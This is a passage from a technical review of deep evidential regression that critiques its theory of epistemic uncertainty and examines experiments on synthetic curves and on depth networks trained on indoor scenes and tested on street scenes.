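The evidential head might only need a better formula for its loss. Amini and colleagues average the density of the target over all candidate Gaussians and then take the logarithm. An alternative, used by many evidential classifiers, is to compute the loss of each candidate and then average the losses. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) calls the first an inner loss and the second an outer loss.

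For the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, the outer loss is

½ [(α/β)(y − γ)² + 1/ν + log β − ψ(α) + log 2π],

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. Here ν appears only in the term 1/ν, which shrinks as ν grows. The outer loss thus pushes ν towards infinity and the epistemic value towards zero, again without regard to the amount of data. The reason is that an average over candidates includes some bad ones, and a network can avoid paying for them by putting all its weight on the best candidate.

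Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved this collapse for outer losses in classification. In their simplest case, a learner estimates a coin's unknown probability of heads. Whether it has seen ten tosses or 100,000, it minimises the loss by putting all its weight on a single value for that probability. Evidential classifiers counter this with a penalty, weighted by λ, that pulls the learner towards a uniform distribution over all possible values. In simulations with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues measured the width of the resulting distribution by its entropy, on a scale from 0 for a single point to 9.967 for the uniform distribution. After ten tosses the entropy was 0.000 with λ = 0.00001, 7.382 with λ = 0.1 and 9.958 with λ = 10. After 100,000 tosses it was 0.000, 1.575 and 4.870. With the two larger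 penalties, the learner becomes more certain as tosses accumulate, as it should, but how certain it becomes depends heavily on the user's choice of λ.

The same three researchers then asked whether any loss could do the job. A loss is a proper scoring rule if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Log loss is strictly proper for ordinary probability forecasts, which is why networks trained with it can learn honest probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the definition to forecasters who hold a belief Q over candidate distributions. The forecaster's expected loss for a report Q̂ is

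S(Q̂, Q) = E_{p∼Q} E_{y∼p} [L(Q̂, y)].

The expected loss is the average loss on y when a candidate p is drawn from the belief Q and a target y is then drawn from p. It depends on Q only through the overall distribution of y. If two different beliefs imply the same distribution of y, every report has the same expected loss under both, so a report that is uniquely best for one is also uniquely best for the other. No loss on single targets can therefore be strictly proper for such beliefs. For example, with the three heads in the table, someone whose true belief has ν = 100 can at best be indifferent between reporting that value and reporting ν = 0.1.

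With the regulariser, the loss is no longer indifferent and can favour a false report over an honest one. Bengs and colleagues prove that losses meeting certain conditions are not proper, and that the loss of Amini and colleagues meets them. For example, a forecaster who knows the exact mean and noise level of the target should honestly report ν = ∞. But the regulariser then makes the penalty infinite unless the target falls exactly on the mean, so reporting ν = 1 gives a lower loss. Because their conditions do not cover every loss, Bengs and colleagues say only that there "seems to be" no suitable one. They conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty has to start from a prior, as in Bayesian methods, and that the prior will influence the answer.

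### The reference distribution

To check a trained network, researchers need a standard that does not come from the evidential loss. Jürgens and colleagues propose the reference distribution. They train an ordinary network on a fresh training set of the same size from the same source, record its prediction at a given input, and repeat this many times. The spread of these predictions shows how much the prediction depends on which training set was drawn. For the bone-age network, this would mean drawing, say, 100 new sets of 12,612 hand X-rays and training a network on each. An evidential head that represents ignorance faithfully should output a similar spread after training on just one of these sets.

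Jürgens and colleagues use this standard in three theorems about evidential losses. Not all of the theorems cover the usual regression head, which is trained with an inner loss and the regulariser of Amini and colleagues, and not all of the earlier results cover it either.

| Result | Losses it covers | Does it apply to the standard head? |
|---|---|---|
| Meinert and colleagues: the loss can always fall by sending ν towards zero | The loss of Amini and colleagues | Yes |
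| Bengs and colleagues, 2022: full certainty at any sample size | Outer losses for classification | No |
| Bengs and colleagues, 2023: an honest report is not optimal | Several classes of loss, including that of Amini and colleagues | Yes, if λ > 0 |
| Jürgens and colleagues: many distributions minimise the loss | Inner losses without a regulariser | To L_NLL only |
| Jürgens and colleagues: collapse to a single point | Outer losses without a regulariser | No |
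| Jürgens and colleagues: the regulariser sets an uncertainty budget | Losses whose regulariser pulls towards a fixed distribution | Not directly |

Minimising a loss plus λ times a penalty gives the same solution as minimising the loss alone while keeping the penalty below some limit. If the penalty measures the distance to a very uncertain distribution, λ in effect sets the uncertainty budget, which is how much epistemic uncertainty the network must spread over its training inputs. The theorem built on this is rather weak, because it states only that for any data source there is some λ and some input at which the head differs from the reference distribution. That could be true even if a well-chosen λ worked perfectly. The evidence regulariser is also a different kind of penalty, since it scales with the prediction error and does not pull towards a fixed distribution.

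*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) gives a unified analysis of many evidential methods, but it too omits the loss of Amini and colleagues. For that loss, it relies on the work of Meinert and colleagues and suggests that the method's empirical success is probably an artefact of optimisation.

Jürgens and colleagues also tested regression on the same cubic curve as Meinert and colleagues. They trained on 100, 500 and 1,000 points and estimated the reference distribution from 100 resampled datasets at each size. The evidential networks had the same hidden layer of 32 units as the ordinary ones. Their predicted means matched the reference very closely, but their epistemic spread did not. With the outer loss, the distribution of the mean shrank visibly towards a point, and a regulariser did not improve it. They then trained 40 networks on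 one set of 1,000 points, changing only the random initial weights. With the inner loss, the learned outputs varied widely between runs, as one would expect if many values fit equally well.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about the standard head, because Jürgens and colleagues replaced the evidence regulariser with the negative entropy of the normal-inverse-gamma distribution (λ = 0.01) to match their classification experiment. Their plots of the spread for the inner loss also show a single run, which they advise readers to interpret with caution.

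In the classification experiment, a regulariser greatly reduced the variation between 40 runs. Yet the distance to the reference distribution stayed fairly large for all six values of λ tested, from 0 to 0.5. If a user retrains a network several times and gets the same epistemic values each time, the values are repeatable, but they could still all be wrong in the same way.

### A comparison with the standard loss

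In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) include an evidential network that follows the setup of Amini and colleagues, with λ = 0.01. Their synthetic problem resembles the oscillating curve that Paplhám and colleagues used. For the reference distribution, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, so its spread reflects random variation in both the sampled data and the initial weights. The table shows averages over the test inputs. The bias is the average deviation of the predictions from the true curve.

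| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Bias, 100 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Evidential head | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.269 | 0.168 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |

With five times as much data, the reference variance fell to about a third, while the evidential value rose more than fourfold when it should have fallen. The two averages happen to agree at 500 points, but this does not show that the values match on each input, and the evidential average had a standard deviation of 0.007 over five runs. Jiménez and colleagues say the evidential method systematically underestimates epistemic uncertainty, but their averages support this at 100 points and not at 500.

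The ensemble and dropout also fall short of the reference. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the ensemble's shortfall to its use of a single dataset, because the disagreement between its networks leaves out how the predictions would change with a new sample. They also tested the ensemble on a real dataset of New York taxi trips. They could not draw new samples at will, so they approximated the reference by splitting 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets. The ensemble's variance was again too low on average. The comparison did not include an evidential network.

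The reference distribution also fails to capture errors that all the retrained networks share. If every network misses the same oscillation, their predictions have a small spread even though they are all wrong. Regret includes this shared error as well as the spread. An average bias of 0.269 implies an average squared error of at least 0.269², or 0.072, relative to the true curve. That is more than twenty times the evidential head's epistemic variance of 0.003 with 100 points.

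Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. This is reasonable for an ensemble but risky for an evidential head, because its estimate can also be far too high. In the cubic example, nearly all of the noise was counted as epistemic uncertainty.

### Are relative values enough?

Defenders of the method can reply that these tests set an unfair standard. Bengs and colleagues themselves stress in their 2022 paper that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth. It is a property of the learner, not the data source, and a learner with a more flexible model should be less certain after seeing the same data. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and do not present their reference distribution as the true answer, since it depends on the network, the loss and the optimiser. They also point out that OOD detection needs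 only relative values, which they think probably explains why evidential methods often do well at it. They tentatively suggest that the scores act as estimates of data density in the network's internal feature space. Meinert and colleagues similarly conclude that only relative changes in the epistemic value are meaningful.

The reply isn't convincing by itself, because the loss fixes neither the order of the epistemic values nor their scale. Suppose that a typical hand X-ray and a photograph of a tulip both get w² = 9 and α = 2. One network outputs ν = 100 for the hand and ν = 0.1 for the tulip, which gives epistemic values of 0.18 and 16.36. Another network does the reverse. Both have the same likelihood on every training example. If each network treats other hands and tulips the same way, the first has an AUROC of 1 as a tulip detector and the second has an AUROC of 0. The regulariser doesn't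 favour the first network either, because it would lower ν for the hand, where the error can be measured, and is never applied to the tulip. A defence based on relative values therefore needs a reason to expect the first network, and that reason has to come from the path that training takes, since the minimum of the loss doesn't provide one.

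## Why the value often rises away from the training data

In demonstrations, the epistemic value of an evidential network is usually low near the training data and rises away from it. The training loss doesn't require this, since it would allow a network to assign more virtual observations to a tulip than to a hand. The best explanation so far is based on how ν changes during training, and it comes mostly from one small synthetic problem.

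### The cubic experiment

Amini and colleagues trained a network on y = x³ plus noise, with x between −4 and 4, and plotted its outputs for x between −6 and 6. The network had three hidden layers and trained for 5,000 steps with λ = 0.01. Its prediction followed the curve closely inside the training interval. Outside the interval, the prediction drifted away from the curve and the epistemic value grew, as it should. This growth depended on the evidence regulariser. When they reduced λ, the value outside the interval decayed towards zero.

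In their replication, Meinert and colleagues used a shallower network and the same λ. They trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) from each of 50 random starts and looked at x between −7 and 7. The epistemic value was again high in the regions without training data. Its shape varied somewhat between starts, but the replication reproduced the overall result of Amini and colleagues.

### How early errors set ν

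The regulariser pushes ν down in proportion to the error, with a force of 2λ|y − γ|. Suppose the untrained network predicts about zero everywhere. At x = 0 this is already correct, so the average error is the average size of the noise, about 2.4. At x = 4 the true curve is at 64, so the average error is about 64. With λ = 0.01, the push on ν is therefore about 0.05 at x = 0 and 1.3 at x = 4.

| x | Average absolute error before training | Push on ν before training | Push on ν after a perfect fit |
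|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.28 | 0.05 |

Meinert and colleagues averaged their 50 networks after each epoch and found that ν fell faster where the errors were larger. The errors in the first epochs largely determined its final value, because the pressure to lower ν weakened as the predictions improved. They conclude that the network's speed of convergence at each point serves as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, which in their words "arguably stretches the canonical definition".

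Learning speed is a reasonable proxy for the amount of data in some cases. A region with few examples contributes little to each training step, so the network's errors there tend to stay large for longer. Meinert and colleagues suggest that the history of convergence therefore contains information about the amount of data. But a region can also be slow to learn because the curve is steep there. In the cubic experiment, the differences in ν between the middle of the interval and its edges come from the shape of x³ rather than the density of the data, because the training points are spread evenly.

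The proxy also depends on when training stops. Because of noise, training keeps pushing ν slightly at every point, however good the fit, so further training slowly reduces the differences that early errors created. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, treats the method as a heuristic for a similar reason. It uses early stopping and an entropy-based regulariser to keep the learned distribution from collapsing to a point. Haußmann and colleagues also warn that the learned epistemic component may not vanish even with infinite data.

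### Why ν does not collapse at once

If the regulariser always pushes ν down, one might expect ν to reach zero long before training ends. This happened when Meinert and colleagues tried a simpler loss, which adds λ|y − γ|ν to a likelihood that does not contain ν. Even with a very small λ, the optimiser quickly drove ν to zero within machine precision.

In the evidential loss, ν also affects the predictive width w, which slows the collapse. Early in training the errors are large, so a wide curve gives a higher likelihood. Lowering ν widens the curve, so both terms of the loss push ν down. As the predictions improve, the curve becomes too wide for the remaining errors. The likelihood term then pushes w back down, which opposes any further fall in ν.

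Once w is about 3, the size of the noise, the optimiser can still reduce the loss by shrinking ν and β together, but only in the right proportion. For example, when α = 2 and ν = 0.03, keeping w at 3 requires β = 0.52. Halving ν alone would widen the curve from 3 to 4.2 and lower the likelihood. The path of constant w is also curved, while the optimiser moves in straight steps, so it keeps overshooting and builds up little momentum. The errors are also small by this stage, and ν falls only slowly.

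To see how much the coupling matters, Meinert and colleagues removed α by replacing the Student-t distribution with a Gaussian of variance β/ν, then trained another 50 networks. The average uncertainties looked similar, but the uncertainties varied much more between random starts. They conclude that having two evidence outputs, ν and α, keeps ν from converging too fast and makes the result depend less on ν's random initial value.

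α settles near 2 because the two terms of the loss push it in opposite directions. The regulariser favours a small α. The likelihood favours a large one, because the noise is Gaussian and a Student-t distribution only becomes Gaussian as α goes to infinity. Going from α = 2 to a much larger value changes mainly the tails of the curve, where there are few targets, so the likelihood gains little and a weak regulariser is enough to stop the rise. Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, make a related point, that it takes a large sample to determine this parameter reliably. An α of 2 therefore does not mean that the network has seen about two relevant measurements.

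The aleatoric estimate peaks near 0.7, although the true noise is 3, because ν is low and a small ν leaves little of the total variance to the noise. The estimate is highest in the middle of the training interval, where ν is largest, and falls towards the edges, where early errors pushed ν further down. Amini and colleagues had reported that the aleatoric estimate was accurate inside the training interval. Meinert and colleagues propose using w itself as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as the epistemic one.

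### What rises outside the interval

The explanation so far covers the pattern in ν, but users usually look at β/(ν(α − 1)), which can behave very differently when ν is this small. With w = 3 and α = 2, a hundredfold fall in ν, from 0.03 to 0.0003, raises the epistemic standard deviation only from 4.18 to 4.24, because nearly all of the variance already counts as epistemic at the higher ν.

A large rise outside the interval must therefore come from a larger total variance, which requires a larger w or an α close to 1. Inside the interval, the targets keep w near 3 because β compensates for changes in ν. There are no targets outside it to constrain w, so if ν keeps falling and β falls more slowly, w grows and the epistemic value grows with it.

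The plots by Meinert and colleagues are consistent with this. When they switched to their new definitions, most features of the old epistemic curve appeared in w instead. They also found that w far exceeds the true noise where the model is very uncertain. An ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance also has such a width, so much of the rise may have little to do with the evidential distribution. Their later rerun of a depth-estimation experiment supports this.

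### Extrapolating the outputs of the head

Far from the training data, the uncertainty value depends on how the network extrapolates. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied this for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. The function such a network computes has finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight line away from the origin it must eventually become linear. In their experiments this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, where a straight line fitted to the predictions always explained more than 99% of their variation. They also proved a rate of convergence to linearity for very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error.

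The proof does not cover the evidential loss, but the argument about linear pieces applies to any ReLU network. In an evidential head, the quantities that become linear are the raw outputs z_ν, z_α and z_β, before the softplus function makes them positive. Since α − 1 is the softplus of z_α, the epistemic value is

softplus(z_β) / (softplus(z_ν) · softplus(z_α)).

For z well below zero, softplus(z) is close to eᶻ. If all three raw outputs are in this range, the logarithm of the epistemic value is approximately z_β − z_ν − z_α, which is linear in distance. The epistemic value then grows or shrinks exponentially with distance, depending on the slopes of the raw outputs.

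Suppose that past the edge of the data z_ν falls by 1 per unit of distance, z_β falls by 0.6 and z_α stays constant. Three units past the edge, the epistemic value is 3.3 times as large as at the edge. If z_β falls by 1.4 per unit instead, the value is 3.3 times smaller than at the edge. Both cases fit the training data equally well, because there are no targets outside the interval.

The cubic experiment happens to favour a rise in the value outside the training data. The curve is steepest at the edges of the data, so the network has its largest early errors there, and ν is already falling as x approaches 4 or −4. Continuing this trend outwards gives a lower ν. A function that is easy to learn at the edges and hard in the middle would be a more informative test. Meinert and Lavin criticise the original test on similar grounds, writing that a network trained on one interval and evaluated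 on a larger one has "no chance" to identify rising epistemic uncertainty. This is too strong as a prediction, since the value did rise in nearly all the published plots, but they are right that the training data contain nothing from which to learn the rise.

The architecture also affects how the value behaves far from the data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, in very wide networks trained to convergence, adding a single layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the activity inside a network, keeps the outputs bounded at any distance from the data. In an evidential head, bounded raw outputs would mean that the epistemic value levels off instead of growing or vanishing. A network's behaviour is also hard to predict from its individual units. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports a GELU network whose outputs diverged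 on both sides, although the GELU itself, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens out on one side.

### A different pattern for images

Unlike x = 7, an unfamiliar photograph has values within fixed limits, and only the combination of pixels is new. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that on such high-dimensional inputs, networks' outputs often move towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a network that outputs a Gaussian, that prediction is the mean and variance of all the training targets.

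They found this on eight image and text datasets and with three losses, including the Gaussian likelihood. Unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the networks' later layers because their features overlapped less with the directions that the weights respond to. The output then came mostly from the network's constant terms, which were close to the best constant prediction. This gives some support to the suggestion by Jürgens and colleagues that evidential scores reflect the density of data in feature space.

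Kang and colleagues did not test evidential heads, but their finding suggests why one might detect out-of-distribution images. If a bone-age network moves towards the best constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, it would give a photo of a tulip an average age and a predictive distribution wide enough to cover most of childhood. Such a constant prediction has large errors on the training data, so the evidence regulariser would make its ν small, and almost all of the variance would count as epistemic.

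How much the value rises would depend on the task. An ideal Gaussian network outputs only the noise variance on familiar inputs, and the variance of all the targets once it has drifted all the way to the constant. The output variance therefore becomes 20 times larger if the inputs explain 95% of the target variance, but grows by only a quarter if they explain 20%. In the second case, a noisy but familiar input could easily have a higher score than an unfamiliar one.

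The drift is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues report that it did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to mislead the network. They used only two regression datasets, and their theory covers a simplified classification network. They say they cannot yet characterise when the effect is reliable.

### The exchange with the reviewers

Most of these doubts arose before the method was published. A reviewer of Amini and colleagues' paper objected that the network is trained only on in-distribution data and that nothing in its structure makes it uncertain elsewhere. A Gaussian process, for example, does have such a structure, because the influence of its training points can fade with distance. The reviewer accepted that the regulariser's effect might extend to some region beyond the data, but asked for an experiment showing that the uncertainty does not fall again further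 out.

Amini and colleagues conceded in their reply that they could offer no guarantee, but argued that their own extensive results, and those of related methods that also train only on in-distribution data, support the claim that uncertainty increases on OOD inputs. They added that training on OOD examples would improve the method, but that needing such examples is often a severe limitation. The plots of the cubic experiment still end at ±6, so they do not show what happens at larger distances.

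When a second reviewer asked why the aleatoric estimates differed between methods, Amini and colleagues answered that one should not expect consistent aleatoric values outside the training region, because there are no data there, "unlike epistemic uncertainty". This part of the reply is harder to accept, because the epistemic value is the aleatoric value divided by ν, and no data constrain ν there either. The epistemic value can be consistent only if the extrapolated ν happens to offset the variation in the aleatoric value.

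The first reviewer raised the score but still called the method's success a "serendipitous coincidence", and asked whether the uncertainty estimates would still be good after much longer training. The meta-review of the paper by Amini and colleagues recommended acceptance because the approach was simple and its results matched deep ensembles with less computation, but noted that the theoretical justification could be improved.

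### Rare regions and noisy regions

The same reviewer's second objection anticipated the explanation by Meinert and colleagues. The reviewer argued that early in training, the predicted evidence will be low wherever errors are large. Later, errors remain large where the targets conflict, so the regulariser will detect noise instead of a lack of data. The reviewer proposed testing with very noisy data in the middle of the training interval, where the epistemic value should stay low despite the noise.

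Amini and colleagues ran this test on a version of the cubic problem and reported that the network separated the two uncertainties. However, for this test they replaced the absolute error in the regulariser with the standard score, which measures the error relative to the expected noise. The result is therefore weak evidence about the usual regulariser, which they used in the rest of their experiments.

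Meinert and colleagues used a synthetic problem to show what the usual regulariser does. The target is 0 except in a pulse 0.005 wide around x = 0.5, where it is 1. If the 1,000 training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about five of them fall inside the pulse. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of x = 0.5 and 0.1 to the right. The network, trained for 600 epochs with λ = 0.01, fitted the pulse badly.

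The epistemic estimate, here 1/√ν, was high around the pulse, so it did flag a rare region that the network had not learned. But it was also higher on the right than on the left, because it included some of the noise there. Even with perfect predictions, the average absolute error is 0.008 on the left and 0.08 on the right, so noise alone makes the regulariser push ν down ten times harder on the right.

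The proposed correction divides the error by the predictive width:

λ |(y − γ)/w|ᵖ (2ν + α), with p = 1 or 2.

If w matches the noise, the average of |y − γ|/w is about 0.8 on both sides, and the push no longer depends on the noise level. Meinert and colleagues plotted the results for the version of the loss without α, using p = 2. The epistemic estimate became symmetric around the pulse, apart from some variation between runs, and the aleatoric estimate also improved. The correction made no significant difference on the cubic problem, where the noise is constant.

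Meinert and Lavin had earlier tested the effect of data density more directly. They placed 300 noisy points around a circle, with many on one side and few on the other, and trained 100 networks to predict the two coordinates from the angle. Unlike the usual head, theirs ties ν to α by a fixed ratio and needs no regulariser. On average, the networks predicted less evidence where the points were sparse, but not all of them did, and the pattern depended strongly on sample size. With fewer points, the networks overfitted. With many more, the predicted evidence was high everywhere, which is reasonable if every part of the circle then has enough data.

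The pulse and the sparse side of the circle are both atypical inputs in this report's sense, with at least a few labelled examples in training. The pulse stands out because those few points cause large errors. Without them, the network would have no errors to learn from at x = 0.5 and would probably continue the flat line through it. Similarly, Meinert and Lavin expect that an ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance will likely interpolate between neighbouring points where data are missing, and underestimate the epistemic uncertainty there.

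## Depth networks trained indoors and tested on streets

The best-known evidence that an evidential head can detect unfamiliar inputs comes from depth estimation, in which a network predicts the distance to every point in a single colour photograph. In 2020, Amini and colleagues trained depth networks on photographs of rooms and tested them on photographs of streets. The networks' uncertainty was almost always higher for a street than for a room. Meinert and colleagues later reran the experiment and found that an ordinary network without an evidential head could also separate street photographs from room photographs.

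### The 2020 experiment

Amini and colleagues trained the networks on more than 27,000 pairs of photographs and depth maps from NYU Depth v2, a collection of kitchens, bedrooms and other indoor scenes recorded with a depth camera. They kept the test scans separate from the training scans and filled in missing depth values. The networks learned to predict the inverse of depth, so very distant objects have targets close to zero.

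Each network was a U-Net that shrank each image in five stages, expanded it again and produced an output for every pixel. The images measured 160 by 128 pixels. The evidential U-Net output four maps, giving each pixel its own γ, ν, α and β. The ensemble and dropout networks output only one map, the prediction. Their uncertainty was the spread between predictions, with no estimate of noise. The team trained each model three times from random starts, for 60,000 steps, and kept the version with the lowest error on validation images.

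The out-of-distribution images came from ApolloScape, a dataset of outdoor driving scenes not used in training. The network outputs an uncertainty for every pixel, but detection requires one score per image. Amini and colleagues therefore converted each pixel's uncertainty into an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and averaged the entropies over the image. Meinert and colleagues, who used the original code, write the entropy of a pixel as ½ log(2πσ²), where σ is the epistemic standard deviation.

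Because the score is an average, it is most sensitive to changes across the whole image. A tenfold increase in σ at every pixel raises the score by 2.3, but the same increase confined to an unfamiliar object filling 5% of an otherwise ordinary room raises it by 0.12. Good results on whole street scenes are therefore weak evidence that a robot could use this score to notice one strange object on a kitchen floor.

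The table gives the main results. The times and sizes are for five networks in the ensemble and five dropout samples.

| Method | AUROC, streets against rooms | Calibration error, rooms | Root-mean-square error, rooms | Time per prediction | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential head | 0.99 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 3 ms | 7.8 million |
| Deep ensemble | 1.0 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 10 ms | 39.2 million |
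| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.99 | 0.126 | 0.031 | 31 ms | 7.8 million |

The evidential network matched the ensemble's accuracy with a fifth of the parameters and ran in about a quarter of the time. With 50 networks or samples, both competing methods took more than 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for most video.

Even with an AUROC of 0.99, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of indoor images could miss between 0% and 20% of street images. It would miss about 5% if the scores for indoor and street images were normally distributed with equal variance. Amini and colleagues report no miss rate, and they give a single AUROC for each method although they trained each model three times.

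The submitted version of the paper contained no AUROC values. In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer asked for them and noted that researchers usually test OOD detection on a range of datasets. Another suggested training on handwritten digits and testing on house numbers. Amini and colleagues added the AUROC values, but ApolloScape remained the only separate OOD dataset.

### What the calibration errors measure

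The conclusion of the 2020 paper mentions "calibrated uncertainty on OOD data", but the calibration errors in the table come from the indoor test images, which are in-distribution. In *Density-Regression*, Bui and Liu (2024) also trained on the indoor images and tested on ApolloScape, and they measured calibration under the shift. Their own model, whose variance grows as the density of an image's internal features falls, had the lowest calibration error.

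The indoor comparison is also odd because Amini and colleagues tested calibration by building intervals from the epistemic uncertainty alone and counting how many ground-truth depths fell inside. Those depths include measurement noise, so the intervals have to allow for noise as well as epistemic uncertainty. If a method measured only epistemic uncertainty, its intervals should be too narrow wherever there is much noise.

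Dropout's intervals were much too narrow. This may be partly because the dropout networks had no output for noise, though Amini and colleagues take it as a failure of dropout. The evidential intervals had nearly the right width, which suggests that the epistemic value already contained most of the noise.

Amini and colleagues also checked whether the uncertainty could identify bad predictions indoors. They removed the pixels with the highest uncertainty and measured the error of the rest. The evidential network's error fell steadily as they removed more pixels, so a robot could reduce its error by ignoring the least certain parts of a depth map. The test does not show whether the removed pixels were noisy or unfamiliar, because errors are large in both cases.

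### Images altered to cause errors

Amini and colleagues then altered the indoor test images with the fast gradient sign method, a simple adversarial attack. For each pixel value, the attack computes whether a small increase or decrease would raise the network's error, then shifts the value by a fixed amount ε in that direction. As the team raised ε in steps up to 0.04, the errors of all three methods grew, and so did the evidential network's uncertainty. In their example image, the uncertainty also stayed concentrated where the predicted depth was most wrong.

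The reviewer who had asked for AUROC values objected that this attack is very simple to detect, and recommended attacks that take the uncertainty estimate into account. The fast gradient sign method only tries to increase the error, not to keep the uncertainty low. An attacker who knows that epistemic uncertainty is used for detection could look for changes that make the depth wrong but keep the uncertainty small. With an evidential head, the attacker would try to raise ν or lower β, and can compute how each pixel affects these outputs as easily as how it affects the predicted depth.

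Amini and colleagues replied that they were not proposing a defence against attacks and only wanted another set of unusual inputs. That fairly describes what they tested, so their results do not show that the epistemic value would reveal a deliberate attack.

### The rerun by Meinert and colleagues

Meinert and colleagues reran the experiment with the original training and testing scripts, changing only the quantity used as epistemic uncertainty. They compared the usual value with the predictive width w and with 1/√ν, their proposed measure of ignorance.

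The usual epistemic value was nearly equal to the width w, which follows from the identity linking epistemic variance to width when ν is small. Since w describes the total spread of the target, including noise, the network had hardly separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The near-equality also explains the good indoor calibration, because training fits w to the actual errors.

Their alternative, 1/√ν, was less useful for calibration and for finding pixels with large errors. This weakens the usual interpretation of the head, in which ν is the amount of evidence behind a prediction. However, their plot of indoor and outdoor entropies leaves out 1/√ν, so the rerun doesn't show whether ν alone could separate indoor images from outdoor ones.

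They then removed the evidential distribution and trained a network to output only the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, with the ordinary likelihood as its loss. They used the standard deviation as the OOD score. Although this standard deviation is meant to represent only noise, it separated indoor from outdoor images. It separated them better after 45,000 training steps than after 26,000, even though its calibration had become worse.

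Meinert and colleagues say they can only speculate about the reason. If the width overshoots the true noise here as it did in their synthetic experiments, the network predicts a large standard deviation for a street image because it fits the image badly, even if the image contains little noise. They add that the width can be used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty only while the true noise is small. They expect that a similar process explains the evidential network's good separation, but that the process is slower because of how the network's loss affects convergence.

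The change between 26,000 and 45,000 steps is also relevant to the question in the NeurIPS reviews about much longer training. Longer training improved the Gaussian network's detection but worsened its calibration. The 2020 experiment doesn't show how longer training affects the evidential network, because Amini and colleagues used the validation error of the predicted depth to decide when to stop training.

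### Detection without a measure of ignorance

A high AUROC in this experiment has at least two explanations. The epistemic value may measure how little the network has learned about a scene, which would make it higher for streets, or it may measure the total predicted spread, which happens to grow on unfamiliar photographs. The Gaussian network shows that the second is enough to produce the separation. The AUROC of 0.99 is therefore good evidence that the score detects streets, but hardly any evidence that it measures how much the network has learned about a scene.

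Dropout's result supports the same conclusion. Amini and colleagues write that dropout "drastically underestimates" the uncertainty on indoor images, and its calibration error is almost four times that of the evidential network. Dropout still had an AUROC of 0.99. Since a poor uncertainty estimate can do as well on this test as a good one, the test cannot show whether the evidential head's estimate is good.

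A better test would include familiar images with a lot of noise. Amini and colleagues give suitable examples in their supplement, where the evidential network and a Gaussian network both assigned high aleatoric uncertainty to mirrors and to dark areas without visible shapes. If the training rooms contained plenty of mirrors, a true measure of epistemic uncertainty should stay low for them, while a measure of total spread should rise. A detector using total spread could then flag a bedroom with a large mirrored wardrobe as out-of-distribution.

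The Gaussian network also weakens the practical case for evidential regression. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper compared its OOD detection only with slow methods that need several predictions. The reviewer argued that evidential regression would have no speed advantage over a method that needs one prediction, so similar performance would no longer be enough. The Gaussian network needs only one evaluation and has two outputs per pixel instead of four. Meinert and colleagues present its separation in plots without AUROC values, so it isn't clear which of the two networks detects OOD inputs better.

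### Two more studies with the same rooms

Hüttel, Rodrigues and Pereira (2023), in *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression*, repeated the test on rooms and streets with a different evidential network, which predicts quantiles instead of a mean. The 95th quantile is the value that the target stays below 95% of the time. Quantiles can describe lopsided noise, which a Gaussian cannot. For depth, they predicted the 5th and 95th quantiles, each with its own γ, ν, α and β.

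This change also requires a different regulariser. Hüttel and colleagues replace the absolute error with the tilted loss, which for the 95th quantile weights the size of the error by 0.95 when the prediction is too low and by 0.05 when it is too high. They multiply this loss by 2ν + α + 1/β. Most targets do not fall exactly on their 95th quantile, so the regulariser keeps lowering the evidence even when the predicted quantile is correct, much as noise does in the original method.

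Hüttel and colleagues used the same data split as Amini and colleagues, a similar U-Net and the same kind of average entropy per image. The evidential network, the ensemble and dropout again all gave clearly higher scores to the streets, with a few overlapping images for the evidential network. Hüttel and colleagues conclude that the evidential network performed as well as the other two, but they give no AUROC, ran the depth experiment once and tuned none of the settings for it. The three methods again looked about equally good at detecting streets even though the ensemble fitted the indoor depths much better, with a negative log-likelihood of −4.70 against 0.56 for the evidential network and 2.33 for dropout (lower is better).

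The study shows that the separation persists with a different target and loss. It uses the same two datasets, so it adds no information about other kinds of unfamiliar images.

Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, found a less favourable result when the depth labels contained errors. They trained a similar U-Net on the indoor images but simulated the depth-camera faults that Amini and colleagues had cleaned away. They compared a Gaussian network, an ensemble, an evidential network and a network that outputs the centre and scale of a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The Laplace network was better at separating OOD images and detecting adversarial ones. The evidential network's uncertainty rose the least on OOD images.

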